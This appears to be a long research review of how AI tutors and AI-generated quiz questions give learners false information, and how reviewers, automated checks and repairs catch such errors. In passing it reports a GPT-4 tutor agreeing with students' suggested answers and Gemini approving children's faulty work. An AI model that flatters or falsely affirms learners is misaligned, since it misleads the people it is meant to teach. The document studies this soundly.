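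These results are compatible with the experiments on stories, because the students in Adams and colleagues' experiment knew that the solutions were wrong. A student who reads a wrong answer key in a quiz believes it is right and has no reason to look for the mistake. Teachers can't count on students to find it, either. In one study, 50 first-year biology students had to say whether scientific models contained an error. They were right 65% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%, even though they knew that there might be errors to find.

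Knowing that something is wrong may not be enough either. Rapp and colleagues cite an experiment by Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011) in which clearly identifying false information could make readers more likely to use it later. Wong (2023) argues that learners need to make deliberate errors themselves and then correct them to be able to apply what they have learned to distant subjects, and that seeing other people's errors, even next to the correct answers, doesn't enable this. The students who learned from the decimal errors had to explain and fix each one.

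A teacher who finds a wrong answer key in a generated quiz could therefore tell the class that the marked answer is wrong and ask them to work out why. For the moons item, students could look up the current counts, then use Earth and Mars to test the claim that larger planets have more moons.

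## What happens when an AI gives learners false information?

Learners rarely notice when an AI tutor gives them false information. In one experiment, these errors roughly halved learners' success on practice problems. But in another, students learned more from mathematics feedback that was always wrong than from no feedback. Both experiments were about tutoring, where an AI comments on a problem the learner is working on, so only some of the findings apply to quiz questions.

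### A chatbot with planted errors

Tiffany Li of the Stevens Institute of Technology (not the Li of the epilepsy study) built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested it on 177 college students and other adults in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* According to the institute's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), participants worked through practice problems on a site like those that host online courses. They could ask the chatbot for help at any time or use an online textbook and search engines. Every reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports.

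Even under these conditions, learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Learners who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none.

Part of that gap reflects reliance on the chatbot rather than belief, since someone can copy a wrong formula into an answer box and soon forget it. Li and colleagues report that undetected errors also harmed learning outcomes and self-efficacy (people's confidence in their own ability), but the figures from Stevens Institute of Technology cover only the practice problems. The study is therefore strong evidence that false help worsens answers to practice problems, but weaker evidence about how much of the false information learners retain.

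People also chose when to consult the chatbot, so those who ran into errors may have differed from those who didn't. The researchers allowed for this with statistical modeling, and a gap of more than 30 percentage points seems too large for such differences to explain.

Many participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with something they already knew. This works for experts, but beginners know too little to notice many conflicts. Other participants assumed that the chatbot knew better because it sounded fluent and confident. People who trusted it less reported its errors more often. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, found the same pattern in people's answers. Trust in the chatbot made people more accurate when its first answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

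In the Stevens study, people with little experience of chatbots and people whose first language wasn't English were less likely to report errors. The drop in practice scores was larger for women and for people who knew less statistics beforehand. The study had 177 participants, so comparisons between these groups are less certain than the overall result, but the finding about prior knowledge fits the way beginners decided what to check. Li suggests that students use chatbots when revising for a test rather than when they first learn a concept.

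### Wrong answers marked as right

Ben guessed that Jupiter had the most moons, and the quiz wrongly gave him the point. An earlier study, *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), comes closest to testing a case like his. Students in an introductory programming course at the University of Illinois read Python code and described in plain English what it did. A much simpler kind of AI than an LLM marked each description right or wrong. It was about 87% accurate, close to the accuracy of the course's teaching assistants.

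To get more grading errors to study, the researchers always marked two questions right and two wrong, whatever the student answered. After each answer, students saw their mark and correct model answers. They then answered altered versions of the same questions, for instance with ">" in place of "<". Some students did this in an online survey (36 in the final analysis) and others while explaining their thinking to an interviewer (29).

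| First answer | Mark it received | Chance of a correct later answer, survey | Chance of a correct later answer, interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 37.2% | 40.3% |
| Wrong | Right (grading error) | 16.3% | 28.8% |
| Right | Right | 67.0% | 67.1% |
| Right | Wrong (grading error) | 36.3% | 61.7% |

These are estimates from a statistical model, since the researchers couldn't randomly assign who would write a wrong answer. The last difference in the interview column is small enough to be due to chance, but the other three are not.

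Students whose wrong answers the program marked right did worst of all. The program also showed them a model answer. Such correct feedback is the best-supported remedy for wrong answers learned from a test, but many students skimmed or skipped it once they had received the point. In the survey, students recognized their mistake 75% of the time when the program marked it wrong, but only 20% when the program marked it right. Some interviewees read the model answers but decided that their own was similar enough.

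In the survey, the error reduced stronger students' chance of a correct later answer more, from 45% to 19%, compared with 24% to 11% for weaker students. Both groups' chances fell by a little over half, so this doesn't really contradict the Stevens result about beginners. But it does suggest that being good at a subject gives limited protection against a wrong mark. Li, Hsu and colleagues think the stronger students may have been more confident in their wrong answers.

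The last row of the table is Ana's case, a right answer marked wrong. In the survey, such a mark cut the chance of a correct later answer by almost half. However, 22 of the 23 answers that went wrong after one still showed that the student understood the code. The students had mostly reworded a good description until it was too vague to earn credit. Ana can't reword "Saturn", so she must either keep her belief or give it up, and we can't tell from this study which she would do.

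A wrong answer key could do more or less damage than these grading errors. The programming students always had a correct model answer to compare with their own, but Ben sees only "Jupiter", perhaps with an explanation of why it is right, so his error should be harder to spot. However, the study compared wrongly marked students with students who learned that they had made a mistake. Much of the harm therefore came from not being corrected, and students who got no feedback would not have been corrected either.

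Newer AI tutors make the same kind of error. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), children shared their screens with Google's Gemini while they solved tasks in Scratch, a programming language made of colored blocks. Of the 1,170 classroom cases the researchers coded, 555 contained a mistake. Gemini missed 371 of these (67%), for example by telling a child that the blocks were nested correctly when they weren't. It invented a mistake in only 48 cases. Current models are still weak at interpreting pictures, so the rate is probably lower when a child types a question instead of sharing a screen. But it is worrying that Gemini missed mistakes much more often than it invented them, because undeserved approval was the more harmful error in the programming course.

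### Do warnings and shorter answers help?

Most chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested a stronger warning with 199 students in a university database course. The students answered a hard question alone, then could revise their answer with help from a tutor based on GPT-4. For some students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check what it had said.

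The tutor often gave poor or misleading help with this question, which the researchers hadn't planned. They suspect it tended to agree when students asked, for example, whether option C was correct. On average, students lost 0.10 of a mark (out of 1) by revising their answers, while their confidence in those answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale.

Students who saw the reminders lost 0.05 of a mark, and those who didn't lost 0.14. The *p* value was 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. If the two groups were about the same size, the true benefit could be anywhere between zero and about 0.18 of a mark. Bo and colleagues recommend reminders as a simple precaution, which seems reasonable, although they warn that the effect may wear off. They measured only the answer that students were revising, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone still believed the bad advice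 a week later.

A warning can also change learners' behavior in an unhelpful way. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, studied 252 seventh graders in Tokyo who practiced algebra with a cartoon fox called Maddox. Some students read that Maddox could make mistakes, while the others read only that they should pay attention to his messages. The warned students asked for an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. Maddox's hints were prewritten and contained no errors, so the extra requests did no harm. If a tutor did give wrong hints, asking it for another would be a poor way to check the first. Canceled classes kept many students from taking the final test, and the researchers report no results for learning.

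In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) returned to the problem by testing two changes to the chatbot. Shorter replies helped people notice logical errors but didn't lead them to consult other sources more. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty made people less likely to adopt its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. One reason may be that learners can't tell which answers to distrust when the chatbot expresses uncertainty about all of them. The researchers also found that people who stopped using the chatbot needed another way to stay engaged with the material.

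These remedies make learners somewhat more careful, but none comes close to solving the problem, because a careful learner who knows little statistics still has to find out which sentence is false.

### Why did wrong feedback seem to help in mathematics?

*When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that looks much milder. The researchers randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, each of which solved 12 mathematics problems in a tutoring program. Three groups received feedback written by an LLM, with errors in none of the feedback for the first group, half of it for the second, and all of it for the third. The fourth received no feedback. The researchers measured learning by asking the same questions before and after each lesson.

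| Feedback | Improvement from first test to second | Compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All accurate | Significant | Learned more |
| Half with errors | Not significant | No significant difference in learning |
| All with errors | Significant | Learned more, but spent longer and were more confused |

The researchers suggest that people in the third group noticed something was wrong, so they spent more time on the feedback and thought harder about the problems. This is plausible, because people who got more errors rated the feedback as less accurate, and those with more prior knowledge were better at judging its accuracy. The explanation also fits the research on erroneous worked examples, in which students benefited from mistakes they knew were there.

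The result can be reconciled with the Stevens study because the two studies made different comparisons. The Stevens learners did worse than people whose chatbot was right, while the mathematics learners did better than people who got no feedback. Feedback with a wrong step in it may still remind a learner of the method, define a term or prompt a second attempt, all of which can help more than no feedback. To conclude that the errors did no harm, we would need to know how the third group did compared with the group that got accurate feedback.

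The subjects and the errors also differed. A learner can often check a line of school algebra by reworking it, but a beginner cannot check a false statement about what a statistical term means in the same way. Learners also soon stop trusting feedback that is wrong every time, but hardly any real product is always wrong. The group whose feedback was wrong half the time is closer to real use, and it showed no significant gain, though with only about 63 people per group, that could be chance. But if learning depended on becoming suspicious, occasional errors may be worse for learners than constant ones because they do not put learners on guard.

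(The published abstract contradicts itself on whether learners found the faulty feedback more useful or less, so that part of the result is best ignored.)

A physics trial supports the same conclusion as the mathematics one. In *From Intuition to Understanding* (Weijers, Wu and colleagues, 2025), university students took a test of basic mechanics whose wrong options matched common misconceptions. Some students then read that GPT-4o was a fallible "peer" that could get up to 40% of the questions wrong, and discussed with it the questions they had missed. The others talked with it about the history of physics. Among the 141 students analyzed, those who had discussed their mistakes scored 73.2% on a second test with different questions about the same concepts, and the others scored 62.7%.

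This is one of the few results here about misconceptions in the strict sense, because the second test required students to apply the ideas to new questions. GPT-4o's warning label was also accurate, since the model answered only 59% of the first test's questions correctly when the researchers tried it. Experts reviewed the conversations, and Weijers and colleagues report initial evidence that students' improvement didn't depend on whether the AI was right.

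This result doesn't show that false statements are harmless. The comparison group got no help with mechanics, so a partly wrong discussion of mechanics only had to be better than a discussion of something else. Both groups had to explain their own reasoning, so that can't account for the gain, but arguing about it with someone might. Everyone who discussed mechanics with the AI had also seen the warning, so the trial can't show what would have happened if they had trusted it fully, as students normally trust an answer key.

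### From 7% to almost none

How much this matters depends on how often AI tutors are wrong, and two studies of real students found very different error rates. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, read all the feedback GPT-4 wrote for 70 students on a mock statistics exam in Munich. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the learning platform Eedi, describes a trial in five British secondary schools in which human tutors supervised an AI maths tutor and could change any message before the student saw it.

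| | Statistics exam | School mathematics tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 | LearnLM, which Google had trained further for teaching |
| Material in the prompt | Question, correct answer, scoring guide, student's answer | Question, student's wrong answer, explanation of the misconception |
| What counted as an error | Anything likely to mislead or confuse a beginner | A factual error |
| Texts checked for the count | All 2,389 | The 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten |
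| Errors found | 167 (7%) | 5 (0.1% of all 3,617 drafts) |

The rates differ by a factor of about 50, partly because the studies counted errors differently. The Munich team included clumsy translations and explanations that were insufficient for the course. The British count would have left out any false message that a tutor approved without changes. Still, the tutors would have had to approve almost 250 false messages for the true rate to reach 7%, which is hard to believe of experienced teachers. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from a real difference in error rates or from different definitions of an error.

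The AI tutors also had different tasks. LearnLM was instructed to guide students toward finding their own mistakes, so many of its messages were questions such as "what made you think that?", which contain little that could be false. It also started each conversation with a human-written explanation of the misconception. GPT-4, an older model, had to judge free-form answers and explain statistical concepts in German.

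Statistics may be harder for models as well. The Hechinger Report describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers had ChatGPT solve each problem several times and kept the most common answer. That reduced the error rate from 47% to 2% in intermediate algebra, but only from 29% to 13% in statistics. Current models would do far better on both, though a difference between the subjects may remain.

The Munich errors were spread unevenly across the 38 exam tasks. Thirteen tasks had none, while two accounted for 64 of the 167 errors. In one of these, GPT-4 kept using a table from an earlier part of the question. In the other, it treated a yes-or-no variable (whether a household had children) as the number of children. An instructor who had tested the feedback on a few sample answers would probably have found both problems.

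Feedback on wrong answers contained an error about 11% of the time, compared with less than 3% for feedback on right answers, so the students who most needed help were also the most likely to receive faulty feedback. Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that students can easily see through from those they can't. A student who writes "0.30 euros" and reads that the correct answer is 30 cents will be annoyed but not misled. A student who reads a fluent, wrong explanation of ordinal variables may copy it into their notes without questioning it. The researchers didn't test whether this happened. Of the students who answered their survey question, 93% found the feedback useful.

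A per-message error rate also understates a learner's chance of seeing an error over a whole conversation. At 7% per message, ten messages would have a 52% chance of including at least one error, if errors were independent. The University of Wollongong counted errors by conversation when it tested a chatbot called SmartTest in a law course. Between 40% and 54% of conversations about legal problem scenarios included some inaccurate or misleading feedback, compared with between 6% and 27% of conversations about simpler short-answer questions.

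### Practice on questions that a teacher has checked

The benefits of AI teaching material are easier to find than the harms, at least when someone removes the bad material first. In the British trial, students who had a supervised session with LearnLM then solved the first problem of the next topic 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a prewritten hint. The advantage over human tutors may be due to chance, since its interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points, but the advantage over hints is fairly certain.

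An, Acharya and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on generated questions in *Enhancing Student Learning with LLM-Generated Retrieval Practice Questions*. They taught two data science courses at Drexel University with about 60 students in all. In one week, the instructor stopped every 10 to 15 minutes so that students could answer five multiple-choice questions, written mostly by Google's Gemini from the lecture notes. Students saw immediately whether they were right and could try again as often as they liked. Two weeks later, the lectures had no such questions. Students took a quiz after each of these weeks, averaging 89% after the week with practice questions and 73% after the week without.

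The difference is too large to be chance, but it has other possible explanations. The two quizzes covered different material, and the second topic or its quiz may have been harder. Fewer students took the second quiz (27, against 31 for the first), and it fell in week nine of a ten-week term. The generated questions probably did help somewhat, because practice tests have helped in most classroom studies, whoever wrote the questions. But the experiment compared generated questions with no questions, so it doesn't show that they help students learn as much as a teacher's own questions do.

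It also says little about unchecked questions. To get five usable questions, the instructor typically had to ask for at least 15, and about two thirds of the output didn't meet the course's needs. An and colleagues list 12 kinds of fault, and several would have misled students who trusted the key:

- A question about selecting part of a table of numbers had no correct option, because the model had miscounted from the end of the table.
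- A question about the cost function in logistic regression, a standard statistical method, offered both "log likelihood" and "cross-entropy", which are two defensible names for much the same thing.
- A question about the "correct order of steps" in a software library treated one suggested order as the only right one.

Other rejected questions were only useless. One asked which system the lecture notes described in the section "What is Spark?" and listed Spark among the options.

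An and colleagues also cite a study by Yusof, who compared 64 education students who had used ChatGPT for practice with 64 from earlier years who hadn't. The ChatGPT group did significantly better on the final exam. But an average exam score can rise even if students pick up a few false facts, as it did in the psychologists' experiments for students who learned some wrong options. To detect such false beliefs, someone would have to record which practice questions were wrong and test students on those points.

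### What carries over to quiz questions

No study described here has tested whether wrong answer keys in unchecked AI-generated questions leave learners with false beliefs. The argument that they do is based on combined results from studies of chatbots, grading programs and invented trivia.

The finding about detection should carry over well to students doing practice quizzes at home. The Stevens learners let most errors pass even though they had a textbook, a search engine, a report button and a cash incentive. A student at home usually has no incentive to report anything, and the quiz presents its answer key as fact. The autograder result should carry over to students in Ben's position, because getting a point for a wrong answer removes the main reason to read on. It applies less well to students who chose the true answer and lost the point, since they have a reason to look again.

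The fall from above 60% to below 30% among the Stevens learners is a poor forecast of what one wrong answer key would do to a student's next exam. Those learners consulted the chatbot while they were still solving the problem, so a false reply went straight into their work. A quiz normally shows the key after the student has answered, so a false key can only affect later questions or tests. The encouraging result from the mathematics trial does not transfer easily either, because those learners read whole explanations that they could check against their own working, while most wrong keys consist of a letter and perhaps two sentences.

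Generated quiz questions are much easier to check than chatbot replies. A teacher can read a question once before the whole class uses it. A chatbot writes each reply on the spot, so checking replies before students see them requires a tutor to supervise every message, as in the British trial. How much checking helps depends on whether the teacher can spot the errors.

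## Do reviewers and automatic checks catch the errors?

Automatic checks are good at finding flaws in a question's form, such as a correct option that is too long, but they miss many wrong answer keys. People can find wrong keys, but they need several minutes per question and often disagree. The best overview is the review by Moore and Diana, who searched the literature up to September 2026 and included 14 reports on checking or correcting multiple-choice questions. Steven Moore co-wrote five of the 14, including the one that introduced SAQUET, the checking program used for the data on item-writing flaws and scores.

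### Three ways to check a question by machine

The simplest automatic checks are fixed rules. A program can check whether the correct option is the longest, whether "all of the above" appears, or whether numerical options are in order. Rules are fast and give the same result every time, but they detect only problems visible in the wording. The moons item would therefore pass even with Jupiter marked as the correct answer.

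Another method is to use an LLM judge, a model that is given the whole question and a list of criteria and asked whether the question meets them. An LLM judge could in principle detect any fault an expert could, including a wrong answer key or a question on the wrong topic. How many faults it detects depends on how accurate the model is on the subject and on which faults the criteria mention.

The third method is to hide the key and have a model answer the question. If the model's answer differs from the key, a person reviews the question. A current model would probably answer "Saturn" to the moons item, which would expose the wrong key. This check can't detect weak distractors or clues, because both make the question easier for the model too. It can also miss a second correct answer. If the options include both 6 and 8 as factors of 24, and the key is 6, a model that chooses 6 will match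 it. Asking the model to judge each option separately as true or false should expose the 8, although none of the studies described here tested that.

### Why 94% accuracy can mean very little

SAQUET, described in *An Automatic Question Usability Evaluation Toolkit* (Moore, Costello and colleagues, 2024), combines all three methods to apply the 19-criterion rubric. For eight criteria it mainly matches text. For five it uses language analysis, for example to compare the nouns and verbs in the stem with those in the options. For the other six it also uses GPT-4 to confirm the result. The researchers tested it on 271 questions from online courses and from students, which experts had already checked against the same rubric. SAQUET matched the experts on 94.13% of the 5,149 yes-or-no decisions (19 criteria × 271 questions).

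The experts had found a flaw in only 356 of those cases. Moore and Diana calculate that a program that never flagged anything would therefore have been right about the other 4,793, for an accuracy of 93.09%. The flaw counts in the 2024 paper allow a more informative comparison.

| | SAQUET | A checker that never flags anything |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.13% | 93.09% |
| Flaws found, out of 356 | about 265 (74%) | 0 |
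| False alarms | about 211 | 0 |

SAQUET found about three quarters of the flaws, which makes it much more useful than its lead of one percentage point in accuracy suggests. But 44% of its flags were wrong. The accuracy figure reflects neither result well, because it comes mostly from agreeing that questions don't have rare flaws.

SAQUET did better at sorting whole questions. It caught 92 of the 103 questions that experts considered unacceptable because they had two or more flaws, but it also rejected 56 of the 168 that experts considered acceptable. That is respectable for a first screening, although an "acceptable" question can still have a wrong answer key.

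The criterion closest to checking for a wrong answer key is that a question should have exactly one correct answer. Experts found 12 questions with more than one, while SAQUET flagged 64. Its published scores imply that it found 10 of the 12 and raised about 50 false alarms. SAQUET checks this criterion by having GPT-4 answer the question, and GPT-4 often failed to identify the correct answer. Moore and colleagues point out that a question isn't flawed just because a model can't solve it. Newer models would solve more of these questions and should raise fewer false alarms.

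Such figures are easy to misread. In an earlier test, in 2023, Moore and colleagues compared a simpler rule-based program with GPT-4 on 200 questions written by students. The program matched 90.87% of the experts' decisions and GPT-4 matched 78.89%. The paper's abstract presents these as the shares of flaws that each method detected, which is a different and much stronger claim. A checker that flagged nothing would probably have matched more decisions than either, because only 7% of the experts' decisions about the 100 questions reused in the SAQUET test recorded a flaw.

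### What LLM judges overlook

In a study included in Moore and Diana's review, two experts found 44 faults in 43 dental questions written by GPT-4. GPT-4 detected 12 of the faults (27%).

| Fault | Detected by GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Duplicate question | 7 of 7 |
| Flawed distractors | 3 of 8 |
| Wrong or missing answer | 1 of 6 |
| Off-topic question | 1 of 23 |

GPT-4 could recognize duplicates by comparing texts, but it missed almost everything that required knowledge of dentistry or of the course. The test included only six wrong or missing answers, so the true detection rate for them could be anywhere from below 1% to 64%. Every question in the test was faulty, so the study didn't measure how often GPT-4 would reject good questions.

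Somewhat newer models have the same weakness. *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine* compares how three models and three experts assessed 85 exam questions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed almost perfectly with the experts about which stems were negatively worded, but agreed poorly with them about more subjective flaws. All three models agreed only weakly to moderately with the experts about whether a question fitted the intended learning outcome.

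A more detailed prompt may not make a model better at judging questions. In *Toward Automated Evaluation of AI-Generated Item Drafts in Clinical Assessment*, Afrin, Ha and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 as a judge for NBME. An early version of GPT-4 had written 512 drafts, and two physicians had rated each one as a helpful or unhelpful starting point for an exam question. The two agreed on 348 drafts and rated most of those as helpful, so a judge that always answered "helpful" would have matched the physicians 80.5% of the time. With a short prompt, GPT-4 matched them 81.5% of the time. Three longer prompts gave it criteria, and two of these also included the physicians' reasons for their ratings of example drafts. With the longer prompts, GPT-4 matched the physicians between 73.2% and 79.2% of the time.

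One of GPT-4's mistakes suggests why. The draft described a patient on a medication known to cause sudden kidney injury, but the key was about blood and protein in the urine, which may not occur in that condition. A physician objected that the stem didn't lead to the answer. GPT-4 called the stem clear and relevant, and suggested only rewording the key to match the other options. It responded to how well the draft read, which LLMs rarely get wrong. It may also have favored the drafts because a GPT-4 model had written them.

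LLM judges may favor generated questions, which could affect any study that uses LLMs to score them. In *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research*, An (2026) had two small models write about 1,000 mathematics questions each. Both models then scored all the generated questions on 24 criteria, along with about 1,000 real questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. On a five-point scale, both gave slightly higher averages to each generated set than to the real questions. Google's model, for example, gave its own questions 4.89 and the SAT questions 4.80. The models weren't told who had written each question, and An suspects that the generated questions were closer to the style they tend to rate highly. A high score from a judge that rates unchecked drafts above expert-vetted questions gives a teacher little reassurance.

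### Screening 1,000 questions with a second model

Having a model answer the question avoids some of these problems, because the model has to give an answer before it can approve anything. Gérard and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this check on pharmacology exams, flagging a question for review when two models gave the same answer and it differed from the answer key.

Moore and Diana report that this check flagged 35.3% of the faulty questions (its sensitivity) and passed 92.9% of the sound ones (its specificity). These percentages match six of 17 faulty questions and 65 of 70 sound ones.

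Suppose a publisher screens 1,000 generated questions this way and 5% of them are faulty. The 5% is an assumption, chosen because it is within the range of wrong-key rates found in medicine.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty questions | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Sound questions | 67 | 883 | 950 |
| Total | 85 | 915 | 1,000 |

The check catches about 18 of the 50 faulty questions and wrongly flags about 67 sound ones, so only about one in five flags is correct. In the original test, more than half of the flags were correct because about 20% of the questions were faulty. Of the 915 questions that pass the check, 32 (3.5%) are still faulty.

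For a student, the drop in faulty items from 5% to 3.5% is small. If errors are independent, the chance that a 20-item quiz contains at least one faulty item falls only from 64% to 51%.

The sensitivity is very uncertain because it comes from only 17 faulty questions. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 62%, so the check might catch anywhere from seven to 31 of the 50. Current models are more accurate on pharmacology than those in the test, which should improve both figures. But a stronger model won't necessarily detect ambiguous questions, since it can choose the same answer as the question's author. It will also miss an error it shares with the model that wrote the question.

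In *Ambiguity Detection in Medical Exams via Large Language Models* (Lombardi, Destere and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers tried a more sensitive check. Four models answered 264 questions from emergency and intensive care exams in Nice. The researchers counted a question as possibly ambiguous if at least two models got it wrong and their wrong answers differed. They reasoned that models giving the same wrong answer might share a misconception, whereas different wrong answers suggest that people could read the question in different ways.

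At least 171 of the 264 questions (65%) met this criterion, far too many to help decide which to read first. It's unlikely that two thirds of the questions were ambiguous. The models' average marks were in the same range as the students', and if a model gets many hard questions wrong, its answers will differ from many correct keys. Lombardi and colleagues reread the parts of the exams that scored worst and confirmed ambiguities there, but they already knew that the models had flagged those parts, and no experts independently checked all 264 questions. They say that some flags may reflect the models' limitations rather than faults in the questions.

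### How long reviewers take, and how often they disagree

Another option is to have people review every question. QUEST-AI, a system for writing US medical licensing questions, uses a group of models to flag faulty questions and then refines them. Afrin and colleagues report that reviewers still flagged 36% of its questions for faults such as a wrong answer key or several correct answers. The reviewers took an average of 3.21 minutes per question.

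At that speed, checking a 20-item quiz takes a little over an hour, which may be longer than a teacher had hoped to spend on the whole quiz. Checking the publisher's 1,000 questions would take one reviewer about 54 hours. Reading only the 85 questions flagged by the second-model check would take four and a half hours but would miss the other 32 faulty questions.

The 36% includes every question that the reviewers did not unanimously accept, so it partly reflects the number of reviewers. The same is true of the immunology result, which counted only the harshest reviewer's score. A teacher reviewing a quiz alone would find fewer faults than a panel of equally competent reviewers. The reviewers also had little chance of guessing which questions needed extra attention, because they could tell AI questions from human ones only 51.8% of the time.

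Reviewers often disagreed at NBME too. The two physicians who rated each draft disagreed about whether it was helpful in 164 of 512 cases, nearly a third. They agreed on the other 68%, but they would have agreed on 59% by chance if each had rated drafts as helpful at random 71% of the time, which was the average rate. The strictest physician found 47% of drafts helpful and the most lenient 89%, though they didn't all read the same ones. Reviewers probably agree more often about wrong answer keys, because whether a key is true is less a matter of taste than whether a draft is a helpful starting point. When they do disagree about a key, the question may have two defensible answers.

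Reviewers may also accept the marked answer because they see it before they have thought about the question. The NBME physicians received each stem together with its marked answer. Reviewers could instead answer first and then check the key, as a human version of the second-model check, which would take almost no extra effort. None of these studies compared the two procedures. Someone also has to act on what the reviewer finds. An expert found six possible legal errors in California's bar exam, but no one acted on them.

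### Do teachers check less when AI does the writing?

A teacher who starts from a fluent draft may be less critical than one who starts from a blank page. Menze and colleagues (2026) had 19 teachers produce 152 questions, some with AI support. Moore and Diana report that the AI-supported questions had more item-writing flaws, and that teachers interacted less when working with AI support. The title of Menze and colleagues' paper attributes the increase in flaws to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

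That explanation is plausible, but the study's design can't establish it. All the teachers did the tasks in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results. Teachers also chose whether to edit the drafts, and those who did may have differed from those who didn't. Software counted the flaws, and on 30 questions that people also rated, about 16% of its individual judgments differed from their consensus.

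The AI drafts could also have had more flaws to begin with. A teacher who checked carefully and removed half of the flaws might still end up with a worse question than one written from scratch. To test for over-reliance, researchers could plant errors in a set of drafts, tell half the teachers that a colleague wrote them and the other half that an AI did, and count the errors each group caught. Teachers should catch more planted errors than the learners in the Stevens study did, because they know the subject, but none of the studies described here measured how many more.

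### Repairs that change the question

If a program can detect a flaw, it can also prompt a model to fix it. *Generating AI Literacy MCQs* (2024) describes a typical system, which its developers used to write 40 questions for grades 7 to 9. One AI agent writes a question, a second checks whether the language suits the grade, and a third looks for item-writing flaws. A supervising agent then approves the question or returns it with the criticism, and the cycle repeats until the question passes or reaches a maximum number of revisions. A question can pass with one flaw of any kind, so a question with two correct answers could get through if it had no other flaw.

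A repaired question can be better written but no longer test what the lesson requires. Moore and Diana describe a pilot in which Firoozi and colleagues (2025) combined six rules with revisions by GPT-4o and a check of the answer key to repair 20 macroeconomics questions. Experts judged 17 of the revised questions to be flawless, but a subject expert found that only 14 still tested what their writers had intended. Between 11 and 14 of the 20 therefore met both standards.

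For example, "Which planet has more than 100 known moons?" is faulty if both Jupiter and Saturn are options. A model could replace it with "Which planet is the largest?", which has one correct answer and breaks no rule but has nothing to do with moons. A checker that saw only the new version could not detect that the topic had changed.

Repairs can also add new flaws. Balepur and colleagues (2026) had three models revise questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether AI models repeat popular falsehoods. An automatic checker found two or more flaws in 97% of the questions before revision and in 64% to 68% afterwards, depending on the model. But it also found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the revised questions. No expert confirmed these counts, so some of the flaws may be false alarms.

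Whether people prefer the repaired versions seems to depend on who evaluates them. Iembo and colleagues (2026) compared 36 health questions with versions revised using ChatGPT. Ten outside evaluators found no significant overall difference, but four of the study's authors, who had practiced applying the criteria together, preferred the revisions. The practice may have made the authors better at noticing real improvements, or they may have wanted the revisions to be better. The study can't show which explanation is right because no outsiders had the same practice.

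Düsterbeck and colleagues (2026) compared two automatic methods for revising 30 biochemistry questions in German, one with a fixed order of steps and one that had learned which order worked best. Six experts preferred the second method's stems but not its options, which fits the other evidence that models write clear sentences more easily than good distractors. The researchers had a model write deliberately bad questions for this test, so the result may not apply to ordinary drafts.

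Repair looks more promising when a person tells the model what is wrong, as specialists did with ChatGPT in the Hong Kong emergency medicine study. But this takes as much expert time as an ordinary review, and it works only if the specialists find the fault.

### Trying questions out on students

Some faults appear only when students answer the questions. For example, six AI questions in Sze's study had negative discrimination even though educators had already checked and edited them. Reviewers also can't tell from reading a question how many students will choose each distractor.

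Automatic flags are a weak substitute for a trial. Schmucker and Moore recommend them for a first screening, especially to find questions that are too easy. In one example from their data, 80% of the questions the screen identified as easy were easy, but it missed more than half of the easy questions. The flags explained about 22% of the variation in difficulty across all subjects and only 3% in mathematics.

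But trials need enough students. If students in the stronger half of a class each have a 70% chance of answering a sound question correctly, and those in the weaker half have a 50% chance, the weaker half of a class of 20 would still do better about 12% of the time. A quiz with 20 such questions would have, on average, two or three that looked suspicious. In a class of 100, the weaker half would do better on a given question less than 2% of the time. In an ordinary class, negative discrimination is therefore a reason to reread a question, but it doesn't prove that the answer key is wrong.

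A trial can also show whether a repair was worth making. Moore and Diana propose giving the original question to some students and the revised one to others, with a few shared questions to make the groups comparable. Scores may be lower on the revised version even if the repair worked. For example, shortening an overlong correct option should make the question harder for students who had been guessing.

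The drawback is that the first students to try a faulty question can learn something false from it. Exam boards avoid this by hiding new, unscored questions among the scored ones and keeping the answers secret. A teacher could similarly collect the answers to a new quiz and, before releasing the key, reread the questions where the strongest students disagreed with it. In the class that took the moons question, nearly all the strongest students chose Saturn, so the teacher would have had good reason to look up the answer before anyone read in the key that it was Jupiter.
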